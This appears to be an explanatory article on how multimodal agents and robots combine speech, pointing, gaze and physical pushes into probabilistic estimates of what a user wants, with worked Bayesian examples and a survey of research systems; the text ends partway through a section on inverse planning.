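# How multimodal agents infer what a user wants from language, vision, predictions and conversation

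## What does it mean for a multimodal agent to infer what a user wants?

A multimodal agent is a computer system that takes in several kinds of input, or modalities, such as speech, camera images and pointing gestures, and acts on a person's behalf. Examples include some household robots, smart glasses and on-screen assistants. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) describe systems that infer a user's goals from inputs including language, vision, predictions about the state of the world and the flow of the conversation.

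A multimodal agent has to infer what a user wants because people leave much of it unsaid. Suppose someone points towards three cups on a table and says "pass me the cup" to a robot. The words and the gesture may not be enough for the robot to tell which cup the person means. The robot may also not know whether the person wants the cup as it is or filled, so it could pick the right cup and still hand it over empty to someone who wanted coffee. The request also serves a larger goal that the person has not mentioned, such as making tea or clearing the table.

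The goal is the state of affairs a person wants to bring about, such as having a hot drink. The intention is what the person plans to do, or wants the agent to do, to achieve it. Here, the person intends the robot to hand over one particular cup. Reference resolution is working out which cup the words and the gesture pick out. An agent can often resolve the reference and finish the task without estimating the goal, but what would help next depends on the goal. Someone making tea will want the teapot, while someone clearing the table will want the other two cups moved.

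### How evidence changes a belief

Many systems represent this uncertainty with probabilities. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the possibilities: each cup gets a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one. The prior is the probability of each possibility before a piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if a given possibility were true. Bayes' rule combines them:

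P(cup | word) = P(word | cup) × P(cup) / P(word)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(word) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the cups.

Suppose the cups are a teacup, a mug and a plastic tumbler, and the robot starts with no reason to favour any of them. This example leaves out the pointing, since combining it with speech takes a further step. For illustration, assume that people who want the teacup say "cup" 80% of the time, people who want the mug say it 30% of the time (they mostly say "mug"), and people who want the tumbler say it 10% of the time. Hearing "cup" then changes the robot's belief as follows.

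| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood of "cup" | Prior × likelihood | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacup | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
| Mug | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| Tumbler | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.083 |

The likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is based on a different assumption about what the person wants. The products add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives the last column.

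Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which means multiplying each probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Three equally likely cups give an entropy of 1.58 bits. After the word "cup", the entropy is 1.19 bits, and it would be zero if the robot were certain.

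The prior can change the answer. If this person drinks from the mug most mornings, the robot might start with a probability of 0.6 for the mug and 0.2 for each of the others. With the same word and the same likelihoods, the probabilities become about 0.50 for the mug, 0.44 for the teacup and 0.06 for the tumbler. The entropy is 1.25 bits, close to the earlier figure, but a different cup is now the most likely. Entropy therefore measures how undecided an agent is, but not whether the priors and likelihoods behind its belief were any good.

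Designers also have to be careful with likelihoods of zero, which rule out a cup permanently because zero multiplied by any later evidence is still zero. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) avoids this in a robot that searches for objects using spoken instructions and pointing gestures. Its language component scores how well each candidate matches the description, then converts the score into a likelihood that stays above a small minimum even for an irrelevant object. A person who says "cup" but means the tumbler therefore still has a chance of getting it.

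### From beliefs to actions and conversation

An agent also needs a way to choose actions based on its belief. Many researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models decisions when the true state of the world is hidden. In the version that He and colleagues use, the state is the robot's position and the hidden location of the object the person wants. The robot can move, look or declare that it has found the object. A transition model describes how each action changes the state (the robot moves, the object stays put), and an observation model gives the likelihoods of sensor readings. A reward function gives a positive score for a correct find and a small penalty for every move and look, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The planner searches for actions that score well given the current belief, taking into account the penalty for gathering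 more evidence.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of the table and the request, it might reply "the white teacup on the left". This reply doesn't include probabilities for the other two cups, though developers may be able to extract them from the model. A VLM can also be one component of a POMDP system. On their physical robot, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to match the spoken description to marked regions of the camera image.

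A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as requesting, confirming or asking for clarification. The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, which *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (Perrault and Allen, 1980) turned into a computer program. An utterance's grammatical form does not determine its dialogue act. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question about ability, but is usually a request. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is normally a request for the time, but a parent leaving a child at a station may want only a yes or no.

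Common ground is what each partner in a conversation believes the others know and have accepted. *Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction* (Pejsa, Saw and colleagues, 2014) cites the standard test from psycholinguistics, that partners need only believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for the current purpose". Passing someone an empty cup requires less understanding than passing a full one to someone who is allergic to milk. Researchers call building common ground "grounding", a word that roboticists also use for reference resolution.

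### From "Put-That-There" to vision-language models

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes an early system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that combined speech and pointing. It ran in a room with a wall-sized screen, a speech recogniser with an active vocabulary of at most 120 words, and a magnetic sensor on the user's wrist. The user could say "create a blue square there" while pointing. The program waited for the word "there", read the cursor's position at that instant and put the square in that position. The word "that" likewise referred to whatever the user was pointing at. Bolt's contribution was to let each modality supply what the other lacked, so a user could move an object without knowing its name. The program held no probabilistic belief about what the user wanted, because it only used the pointed position to fill a gap in the command. In later work on the system,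 *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognisers would never be fully accurate, and used spoken questions to resolve ambiguous input.

Meanwhile, plan recognition researchers were studying how an observer infers goals from actions. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, treated understanding someone's actions as inferring the goal and arranging the actions into a plan to reach it. Perrault and Allen applied this idea to utterances. In one example, a customer asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk answers "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them, though the customer may have planned to get them without help. Perrault and Allen's program, which simulated an information clerk at a railway station, used rules of plausible inference, such as that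 someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. Because the rules didn't guarantee correct conclusions, the program used heuristics to rate competing interpretations.

Utterances like these differ from actions that nobody means as a message. Kautz (1991), in *Plan Recognition*, distinguishes "intended" recognition, where the observer can assume that people are deliberately acting in ways that make their intentions clear, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer cannot make that assumption. Understanding "Pass me the cup" is intended recognition, while interpreting a glance at the kettle is usually keyhole recognition.

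Probability gave plan recognition a way to compare explanations that all fit the evidence. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (1989) wanted to explain why people jump to conclusions about a character's plans more readily than about a real person's. They built a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by conditional probabilities, and varied one prior, the probability that two mentioned things are the same. The network gave story-like or lifelike interpretations depending on this prior, much as a different prior changed the leading cup in the example above. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), they set out rules for building such networks from a store of general knowledge and finding the most probable plans.

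*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how Microsoft applied these methods to office software. Its assistant for Excel inferred a user's needs from menu searches, pauses, undone commands and typed questions. Before building it, the team ran an experiment in which human experts watched users' screens from another room and typed advice. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but were typically unsure. Mistaken advice misled users, who took it seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, which gave the experts false confirmation that they had guessed right. An automated system runs the same risk if it treats behaviour prompted by its own suggestions as independent evidence.

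The Lumière prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It maintained a probability distribution over the user's needs, updated it with each action and, when the user typed a question, combined the evidence from actions and words. The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in 1997 lacked much of this inference. It covered more goals, up to thousands in each application, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a few recent actions. When the user typed a question, it ignored those actions and the context. It also offered the results of its inference only on request, whereas the prototype could volunteer help once the probability that the user needed it passed a threshold.

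*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed twelve design principles for systems in which either the person or the software may take the next step. Its example, LookOut, read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then waited, asked or acted, depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks. When LookOut could not identify a specific day, it opened a view of the likely week. The paper added an idea to plan recognition, that an agent can offer less specific help when it has a less specific idea of what the user wants.

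Lumière's builders had to define the user's possible needs and assess their probabilities with experts, whereas a modern VLM can respond to requests that nobody listed beforehand. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) attributes the step from assistants to agents to advances in language models and VLMs. It describes smart glasses that answer questions about what the wearer sees, and agents that should pick up a user's needs from context as well as from explicit requests. It also reports that VLMs still invented faulty action plans, and that they spend capacity on visual and textual detail that planning does not require. Most of these models give an answer without showing how probable each possible goal is, which Lumière displayed as a bar chart.

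### Explicit beliefs and end-to-end models

A robot that follows instructions turns camera images, its joint positions and a sentence into movements. *TiPToP* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with the same inputs and outputs. A modular system divides the work among components for tasks such as perception and planning, while an end-to-end system uses one network trained to go from inputs to actions. A modular system doesn't always have an explicit belief, because its components may pass on only a single best guess, in which case it too loses the probabilities of the other cups.

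Engineers can trace a mistake when the agent's belief is explicit. If the robot brings the tumbler, they can check whether the prior was odd, the recogniser misidentified the word or the likelihoods were wrong. Pejsa and colleagues built this tracing into an animated assistant outside an office. For each variable, such as who spoke or what a visitor wants, the program stores the entropy of its belief and the lower-level uncertainties that may have caused it. Uncertainty about what a visitor wants might then be traced to uncertainty about which of two people was talking. According to He and colleagues, their approach also lets designers replace one component without rebuilding the rest, and it needs less training data than an end-to-end model.

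A drawback of modular systems is that people have to decide what the system can represent. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these systems typically handle only predefined tasks and need extensive engineering to adapt to new ones. *Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) similarly criticizes handcrafted functions for oversimplifying the path from language to action. If a system's belief covers only three cups, it can't represent the possibility that the person meant the jug. Bayes' rule won't reveal the omission. If the evidence fits all three cups equally badly, dividing by the total restores the prior, so the belief looks as if there had been no evidence. Designers can add a "none of these" possibility, but only if they anticipate the need for one.

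End-to-end systems don't use that list. The leading kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model, a VLM trained to produce robot actions. It can retain what the VLM learned from text and images, but it has no separate component that records which object the instruction referred to. To find out whether the instruction's wording affects the robot's actions, researchers have to intervene inside the network.

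Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested how instructions affect the actions of two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 steps sampled from recorded robot demonstrations. They kept the images the same but changed the instruction by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming objects that were not in the scene, or deleting the text. They then copied a layer's internal activity from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one, and measured how far the predicted movement shifted. A large shift means the layer carries information relevant to the action. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions. They reacted relatively little when the instruction named an absent object, a case in which a person would hope the model asks a question. The method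 shows where in the model language influences the action, but not whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly.

Other work makes these networks somewhat less opaque. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies internal features for concepts such as "slow" and shows that adjusting them changes the robot arm's speed. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes models that write out their reasoning or intermediate instructions, which users can sometimes correct. Written steps are easier to check than internal activity, but a sentence such as "pick up the teacup" doesn't show how close the model came to choosing the mug. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) places a learned "belief state" inside the network. It tracks the progress of the task, such as whether the gripper has made contact,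 but is not a distribution over what the user might want. A separate intent vector stays fixed throughout the task.

A system that can be inspected is not necessarily accurate. Modular agents that explicitly selected a target, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their VLMs, also had low success rates on *GeoMind* (2026), a benchmark of spatial understanding in robot manipulation. Systems with explicit beliefs have done better on narrower problems. A search robot from He and colleagues found its target in 89% of simulated trials on average when it combined modalities, but they tested it on a physical robot only qualitatively.

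## How are words, sight and pointing combined into one estimate?

Fusion means combining evidence from several modalities into one belief. Systems with explicit beliefs usually do this by extending the update that the robot made on hearing the word "cup". Each modality supplies a likelihood for every candidate object. The system multiplies each object's likelihoods together, then divides the result by the total across all objects, as before.

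### The product rule

Suppose a robot hears a word w and sees a gesture g, and let t stand for the target, the object the person wants. Bayes' rule gives:

P(t | w, g) = P(w, g | t) × P(t) / P(w, g)

The difficult term is P(w, g | t), the probability of this word and this gesture together if the person wants t. To fill it in directly, a designer would have to know how often people who want the mug say "cup" while pointing four degrees to its left, and the same for every other pairing. The term splits into two factors:

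P(w, g | t) = P(w | t) × P(g | w, t)

This step is exact, but the next one is an assumption. Suppose that for an observer who already knew the target, hearing the word would be no help in predicting the gesture. Then P(g | w, t) equals P(g | t), a condition that statisticians call conditional independence. Substituting it gives the product rule, in which the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(t | w, g) ∝ P(t) × P(w | t) × P(g | t)

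The designer can now model speech and pointing separately. The system leaves out the factor for a missing modality and adds a factor for each new one. The search robot that He and colleagues built also has a factor for its camera. This factor is highest when an object is in the centre of the view and at a favourable distance. Their program adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors, which gives the same answer and avoids very small numbers.

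### From a pointing arm to a likelihood

The product rule needs P(g | t), the probability of the observed gesture if the person wants a given object. He and colleagues calculate it from an angle. Their software locates the person's joints in the camera image and draws three lines to the wrist, from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow. The average of these lines is the pointing direction. For each candidate, the system measures θ, the angle at the wrist between the pointing direction and the direction of the candidate, and calculates:

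P(g | t) = exp(−θ² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the spread, which sets how quickly the likelihood falls away from the pointing line. An object on the line scores 1, one that is one spread away scores 0.61, and one that is two spreads away scores 0.14. The result is a soft-edged cone with its tip at the wrist, which widens when the three lines disagree.

He and colleagues tested the cone on YouRefIt, a dataset of 4,221 examples of people referring to objects with speech and pointing. The cone's direction was off by 14.4 degrees on average, compared with 17.0 degrees for the shoulder-to-wrist line and 24.4 degrees for the eye-to-wrist line. These figures leave out the 7% of frames in which the software found no person. The best line also varied with the scene. The elbow-to-wrist line was often the most accurate for low objects but overshot high ones.

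At a distance of two metres, 14.4 degrees spans about half a metre, enough to include several cups. Pointing this accurate can narrow the search to part of a table, but often can't identify a single cup on it.

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) models the part of this error that arises because people judge a target's position with their eyes but point with a finger that is somewhere else. For each point in the scene, the system calculates which way the finger might aim if that point were the target. It assumes, based on studies of human vision, that people misjudge a target's direction by about 0.044 radians (2.5 degrees) and its distance by about 4%. The person might therefore perceive the target anywhere in a small cloud around its real position, and this cloud covers a range of directions from the fingertip. The system adds the camera's error in measuring the finger, then calculates how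 probable the finger's observed direction is within that range.

The spread in this model depends on where the object is. For a cup 2 metres from the person's eye and 1.4 metres from the fingertip, the error in direction is about 9 centimetres at the cup, or 3.6 degrees measured from the fingertip. For a cup 70 centimetres from the eye and 30 centimetres from the fingertip, the error is only 3 centimetres, but it covers almost 6 degrees because the fingertip is so close. Errors in judging distance affect where the finger points when someone points from the hip, but not when the fingertip is on the line of sight, because the finger then points the same way whether the target seems near or far.

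### Scores from words and images

The earlier cup example assumed frequencies for each word. No designer can list such frequencies for a request like "something to drink from that won't break", but a VLM can work out which objects fit it. Lu and colleagues give the instruction and the camera image to GPT-5.6 Sol, which draws a box around each candidate and assigns it a confidence score between zero and one. A segmentation model then traces the object inside each box, and a depth camera converts the outline into points in space. The system multiplies the VLM's score by the gesture likelihood at every point, keeps the highest result for each object and normalises across objects. Using the highest result instead of the sum prevents a large object from winning just because it has more points. The same procedure works for regions, such as the part of a table that someone means by "here".

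The VLM's score reflects both how well the words fit an object and how plausible the object is in that scene. It therefore stands in for P(t) and P(w | t) together and is not strictly a likelihood. Lu and colleagues treat the scores as relative weights, which does not establish whether they are true probabilities.

The way a system consults the VLM also affects the scores. On YouRefIt, He and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, which their physical robot uses, GPT-4o chooses among marked regions of the image. In the second, a network called Grounding DINO detects objects that match a text. GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and Grounding DINO 62%, but Grounding DINO did better on descriptions that combined an attribute with a location (96% against 82%).

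A developer could skip the geometry and ask a VLM what the hand in a picture is pointing at, but in one test VLMs did this much less accurately than people. *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them with questions about first-person images of pointing hands. People averaged 95.9%, the best of the four closed models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7%, and random guessing scored 30.2%. Models often chose an object that was close to the hand or visually prominent instead of following the line of the finger. Training on simulated images raised one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 58.2% to 77.8%, which suggests that a shortage of examples is part of the problem. Newer models may do better.

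*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) reports that models have a similar bias towards prominent or central objects in video, and that they confuse the order when someone points at several things in turn. These mistakes can affect even a system that handles the geometry separately, because if the hand is visible in the image, the VLM's scores may already include a poor interpretation of the gesture. The system then multiplies those scores by its better geometric estimate.

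### The three cups with pointing added

Suppose a VLM uses the words and the scene to score the teacup 0.5, the mug 0.4 and the tumbler 0.1. The person is also pointing, and the cups lie 12, 4 and 3 degrees off the pointing line, respectively. The calculation below uses a spread of 10 degrees.

| Cup | Word-and-scene score | Angle off the line | Gesture likelihood | Product | Fused belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
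| Teacup | 0.5 | 12° | 0.487 | 0.243 | 0.344 |
| Mug | 0.4 | 4° | 0.923 | 0.369 | 0.521 |
| Tumbler | 0.1 | 3° | 0.956 | 0.096 | 0.135 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.708, gives the last column. The mug is now the most likely cup because it does well both on the words and scene and on the gesture. The robot would choose the teacup from the words and scene alone, and the tumbler from the gesture alone, though only by a narrow margin (0.40, against 0.39 for the mug and 0.21 for the teacup).

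Adding the gesture also raised the entropy from 1.36 to 1.41 bits. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average if the model is right, but a single piece can increase it by favouring a cup that had seemed unlikely.

### What the weights do

He and colleagues use a more general version of the product rule, in which each likelihood has an exponent:

P(evidence | t) ∝ P(vision | t)^a × P(gesture | t)^b × P(language | t)^c

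The exponents a, b and c are the weights. If all three are 1, the formula is the ordinary product rule. A weight of 0 turns every likelihood for a modality into 1, so the system ignores that modality. A weight of 2 has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice.

Halving the weight on the gesture means taking the square root of its likelihoods, which brings them closer together (0.70, 0.96 and 0.98). The fused belief becomes about 0.42 for the teacup, 0.46 for the mug and 0.12 for the tumbler. The mug's lead shrinks from 18 percentage points to 4. If the weight falls below about 0.35, the teacup leads again, so the designer's choice of weight can determine which cup the robot fetches.

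With a cone-shaped likelihood, lowering the weight has the same effect as increasing the spread. For example, halving the weight is equivalent to widening the spread from 10 degrees to about 14. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, trained a network to set a new weight for each input when making medical predictions from sources such as X-rays and laboratory results. They explain that only the combination of weight and spread affects the predictions, so training cannot determine the two separately. A learned weight of 0.3 therefore does not mean that the source is right 30% of the time.

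Palo and colleagues also prove that, for bell-shaped (Gaussian) estimates of continuous quantities, lowering a weight always makes the fused estimate less certain. This result does not extend to a choice among cups. In the example, reducing the gesture's weight to zero lowers the entropy from 1.41 back to 1.36 bits, because it removes the evidence that disagreed with the words.

Fixed weights have a further drawback in casual conversation, where people move their hands without pointing at anything. *IntenBot* (2026) describes a robot that accepts speech, gaze, gesture, facial expression and body language, and argues that such a system has to filter out irrelevant modalities. In the formula, a stray wave of the hand should get zero weight, even if the same person's next gesture should get full weight.

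### Why "that one" strains the independence assumption

The product rule assumes that, once the target is known, the word does not help to predict the gesture. This is doubtful for "that one". Someone who says "that one" is probably relying on the gesture to identify the cup, so they have a reason to aim carefully, while someone who says "the white teacup on the left" may only wave in its direction.

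The product rule leaves out what the phrase "that one" suggests about how far to trust the gesture. The phrase fits all three cups equally well, so its likelihoods are equal and it leaves the belief unchanged. But suppose that people point with a spread of 5 degrees when they say "that one", instead of the usual 10. The teacup's probability would then be 0.03. A system that kept the spread at 10 degrees would give it 0.21 and might keep treating it as a serious candidate.

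Research on how people communicate supports this doubt. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) cites findings that people point when an object is hard to describe or the scene is complex. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026) models an instructor who chooses words and gestures together, weighing the effort each requires. When speaking takes a lot of effort, the model predicts shorter and more ambiguous utterances, probably with gestures. The system built by He and colleagues ignores this link between pointing and words like "that", as they acknowledge. A designer could represent it by making the spread depend on the words.

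Modalities can also share errors. If a person mistakes the sugar bowl for a cup, both their words and their gesture will be misleading, and multiplying the estimates from each makes the mistake look well supported. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) relates the size of this distortion to the correlation between the modalities' errors. The average correlation on one emotion dataset was 0.16, which the paper describes as modest. That figure may not apply to speech and pointing, because people deliberately coordinate them.

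### Gaze and physical pushes

An eye tracker can be far more precise than a camera watching an arm. *GazeSplat* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used one with an error of about 1 degree to tell a robot which object a person meant by phrases such as "this one". In 330 trials with participants standing still, a single line of sight identified the right object in only 116, mostly because the line hit the background or another surface that the system could not match to an object. Liu and colleagues replaced the line with a narrow cone. Their program samples many directions around the measured gaze, gives more weight to those near the centre and records which object each one meets in a three-dimensional map of the room. It then adjusts for object size so that large objects have no advantage. This method identified the right object in 281 trials, or 85%.

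Accuracy fell to 65% when a competing object was less than 1 degree from the target. Among those close cases, the system was right in only 3 of the 18 trials where something partly hid the view. The tests involved six people in rooms mapped beforehand.

Gaze is also difficult to interpret because people look at many things they do not want. Liu and colleagues use timing to narrow the choice. Their program searches from 2 seconds before the person says "this" to 0.6 seconds after. It considers only objects that the person looked at for at least 0.3 seconds and that match any noun in the request, then chooses the one closest in time to the word. "Put-That-There" also used the timing of a word, but it read the pointed position at a single instant. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) notes that capturing gaze at a single moment also limited GazePointAR, a more recent headset assistant.

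Septon, Leclercq and Dumas (2025), in *Leveraging Pronoun Disambiguation in Multimodal Interaction for Contextual Understanding of Voice Assistant*, use a vision-language model (VLM) to combine a spoken question with gaze. Their headset records the wearer's gaze throughout the question and overlays it on a photograph as a heat map. The VLM receives the question, the original photograph and the version with the heat map. In a test with five people, it answered 22 of 30 questions satisfactorily. The study did not test the VLM without the heat map, so it does not show how much gaze contributed.

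*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso et al., 2026) applies the product rule to gaze and hand control. Twenty people steered a robot arm with a game controller while an eye tracker followed their gaze on the screen. The system multiplied the likelihood of the arm's motion by the likelihood of the gaze, and blended in some of the previous belief so that a single noisy reading had less effect. It reached 90% confidence in one of six objects after 2.6 seconds on average. The independence assumption is questionable here too, since people tend to look where they are steering. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested the system without gaze.

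Touch can also be evidence. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a small robotic blimp that people direct by pushing it and by saying "left", "right", "straight" or "back". After a push, the system measures the blimp's drift for five seconds and compares its direction with the direction it would take towards each possible goal. Each push has a fixed total weight, however many sensor readings are taken in that time. If the system treated every reading as independent evidence, a single push could outweigh anything the person said later. A spoken direction then raises the probability of goals on that side of the blimp.

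Five participants tried to send the blimp to one of eight goals, with 100 trials for each way of communicating. When they could use both pushes and speech, the blimp reached the right goal within five interactions in 86 trials, compared with 63 for speech alone. Pushing alone often worked on the first attempt, but if it failed, the person had to walk over to the blimp and push again. All five participants said they had settled on pushing first and then correcting by voice. The push gave a rough direction, and the spoken correction narrowed down the remaining goals.

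### How much does combining modalities help?

Lu and colleagues measured the contribution of each modality by removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. They tested it in 100 real scenes, at distances of up to three metres. Some instructions had ambiguous words, some had ambiguous gestures and some had both.

| Version of the system | Correct target | Correct target among top two |
|---|---|---|
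| Full system | 83% | 95% |
| Without words and scene (pointing only) | 51% | 76% |
| Without pointing (words and scene only) | 46% | 64% |
| Simpler pointing model (distance from the line) | 76% | 89% |
| Marked image regions instead of direct VLM boxes | 77% | 85% |

Removing either modality lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, too large a drop to attribute to chance in 100 scenes. The advantage over the simpler pointing model is less certain, because it was only seven scenes. However, the detailed error model clearly improved the probabilities. Lu and colleagues scored each version with a measure that penalises low probabilities for the correct target, and the simpler model's penalty was about two and a half times as large (2.91 against 1.17). This matters because their agent uses these probabilities to decide whether to ask a question.

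One of the robot tasks shows how the modalities complement each other. A person asked the robot to put down a cup and pointed to the place. Based on the geometry alone, the floor and the area near a bin were both likely destinations. The VLM rated a table as more likely, and the combined estimate identified the correct part of the table.

He and colleagues tested their search robot in five simulated grid worlds that varied in size and ambiguity. Its success rate was 89% with both language and gesture, 71% with language alone, 62% with gesture alone and 48% with no instruction. The average search took 77 steps with both language and gesture, compared with 162 with no instruction. The researchers generated the instructions from their own models of speech and pointing, so these results do not show how well the method handles the way people coordinate the two.

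Whether gesture or language helps more depends on the scene. In a separate test, He and colleagues placed three identical red cups among five objects and let the robot look ten times without moving. Language reduced the entropy of the robot's belief by 34%, less than the 41% for gesture, because no description of a red cup could tell the three apart. Using both reduced it by 61%.

### When the evidence is wrong or conflicting

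He and colleagues also gave the simulated robot bad instructions. It found the target in 17% of trials when the gesture was wrong, 9% when the language was wrong and 2% when the two conflicted, compared with 48% when it received no instruction.

A robot without instructions starts out treating every object as equally likely to be the target, so it has to search. A misleading instruction concentrates its belief on the wrong object before the search begins. The camera can do little to correct this, because seeing a cup clearly doesn't show whether it is the one the person wants. With conflicting input, the robot also stopped searching sooner than it did with correct instructions, after 59 steps on average.

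The three cups suggest one possible reason why conflicting input did worse than a single wrong modality. The words favoured the teacup and the gesture favoured the tumbler, but their product was highest for the mug, because multiplication favours a compromise. If one modality is right and the other wrong, the person wants either the teacup or the tumbler, so the mug is a mistake in both cases.

In an extreme case, the compromise can look certain. Suppose the words give probabilities of 0.99 for the teacup, 0.01 for the mug and 0 for the tumbler, while the gesture gives 0, 0.01 and 0.99 respectively. Only the mug has a product above zero, so its fused probability is 1. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) discusses the same weakness, known as Zadeh's paradox, in Dempster–Shafer fusion, a related method that can also assign weight to groups of possibilities.

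Entropy detects such conflicts poorly. Suppose the words and scene now give the three cups probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the cups lie 30, 15 and 2 degrees off the pointing line. With the usual spread of 10 degrees, the mug's combined probability is 0.60 and the entropy is 1.38 bits. The entropy is slightly lower than in the first example, as if the robot were more certain, although the words and the gesture disagree much more strongly.

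The problem does show up in the total of the products before division, which was 0.708 in the first example and is 0.049 in this one because no cup fits both the words and the gesture well. Dividing by the total discards this information, so a system has to record it first. Designers also need to know what totals are normal, since an unusual gesture or a poor camera angle can lower the total too. A system can also compare the beliefs that each modality would produce by itself. Here, the words give the teacup 0.90 and the gesture gives the tumbler 0.74. Neither check shows which modality is wrong, but the robot could use either one to decide when to ask the user.

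A system can also reject weak evidence before using it. Liu and colleagues accept a gaze match only if its score is high enough and far enough above those of the other candidates. In a test on 396 glances, this filter reduced the error rate among accepted matches from 19% to 11%. It rejected 39 wrong matches and 17 correct ones.

Learned weights don't always protect the estimate from bad input. When Palo and colleagues corrupted their medical data in ways the network had not met in training, the weights responded differently from one modality to another, and they failed under severe corruption. A mistaken gesture is a harder problem, because a person who points steadily at the wrong cup produces a clean signal, and a measure of signal quality won't detect the mistake.

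An agent also needs a way to recover from the errors that get through. The blimp's program represents its belief as a large set of guesses about the goal. After each push or command, it copies the guesses that fit and drops the rest. One misleading push could therefore eliminate every correct guess permanently, just as a likelihood of zero would. Koley and colleagues prevent this by always keeping a few guesses for each goal.

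A simulation also tested how the program recovers from a bad starting belief, with 40% of the initial guesses placed on the goal farthest from the true one. The program needed 1.88 interactions on average to find the right goal, compared with 1.75 when the guesses started evenly spread. The starting belief in that test was misleading, but the later cues were informative. Keeping every goal under consideration helps only if better evidence arrives, and the blimp's users could supply it because they saw where the blimp was going and could correct it.

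## How does an agent infer a goal from what a person does and what would happen next?

Pointing and gaze mostly help an agent pick out an object. A person's actions can also reveal the goal behind a request, sometimes before the person speaks. For example, someone who fills a kettle probably wants a hot drink.

Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and searches for actions that achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the observed actions and asks which goal would make them sensible. After each action, the agent does the following for every goal it considers possible:

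1. It lists the actions the person could have taken at that moment.
2. It predicts the state of the world that each action would lead to.
3. It estimates the cost, in time or effort, of reaching the goal from each of those states.
4. It uses the costs to calculate how probable the observed action was. This is the likelihood.

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the prior, as it did for the word "cup". Agents can also predict what people are about to do, such as leave a conversation, but inverse planning uses predictions about where each action leads. Filling the kettle is evidence that the person wants tea only because the agent predicts that this is a step toward boiling water.

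### The Boltzmann rule

People don't always take the cheapest route to what they want. If an agent assumed that they did, a single detour would give the true goal a likelihood of zero and rule it out permanently. Many systems avoid this with the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes cheaper actions more probable without making the others impossible:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g))

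Here a is the observed action, s is the current state and g is the goal. Q is the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The sum covers every action a′ the person could have taken, including the observed one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between Q values.

If the rationality parameter β is zero, every action is equally probable whatever the goal, so the agent learns nothing about the goal from the person's behaviour. As β increases, the person becomes more likely to take the most efficient action towards their goal, and each action becomes stronger evidence of what that goal is.

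A low β can mean that the model is missing something rather than that the person is careless. Someone who walks around a wet patch on the floor will seem irrational if the model leaves out the wet patch. An unusual goal and a poorly pursued ordinary goal can also produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't fully tell them apart.

### Tea or clearing up?

Suppose a person is standing at a kitchen counter, with a kettle five steps to the left and a tray five steps to the right. The robot considers two goals equally likely: making tea, which requires the kettle, and clearing the table, which requires the tray.

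The person steps left. If the goal is tea, reaching the kettle takes five steps in total, including this one. Stepping right first would have made it seven, because the person would have had to come back. If the goal is clearing the table, stepping left makes the route two steps longer than stepping right would. With β at 0.5, the Boltzmann rule gives the step left a probability of 0.731 under the tea goal and 0.269 under the table goal.

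The person takes another step left, then asks, "Have you finished with these?" We assume that someone clearing the table is twice as likely to say this.

| Evidence | Likelihood if making tea | Likelihood if clearing the table | Belief in tea afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
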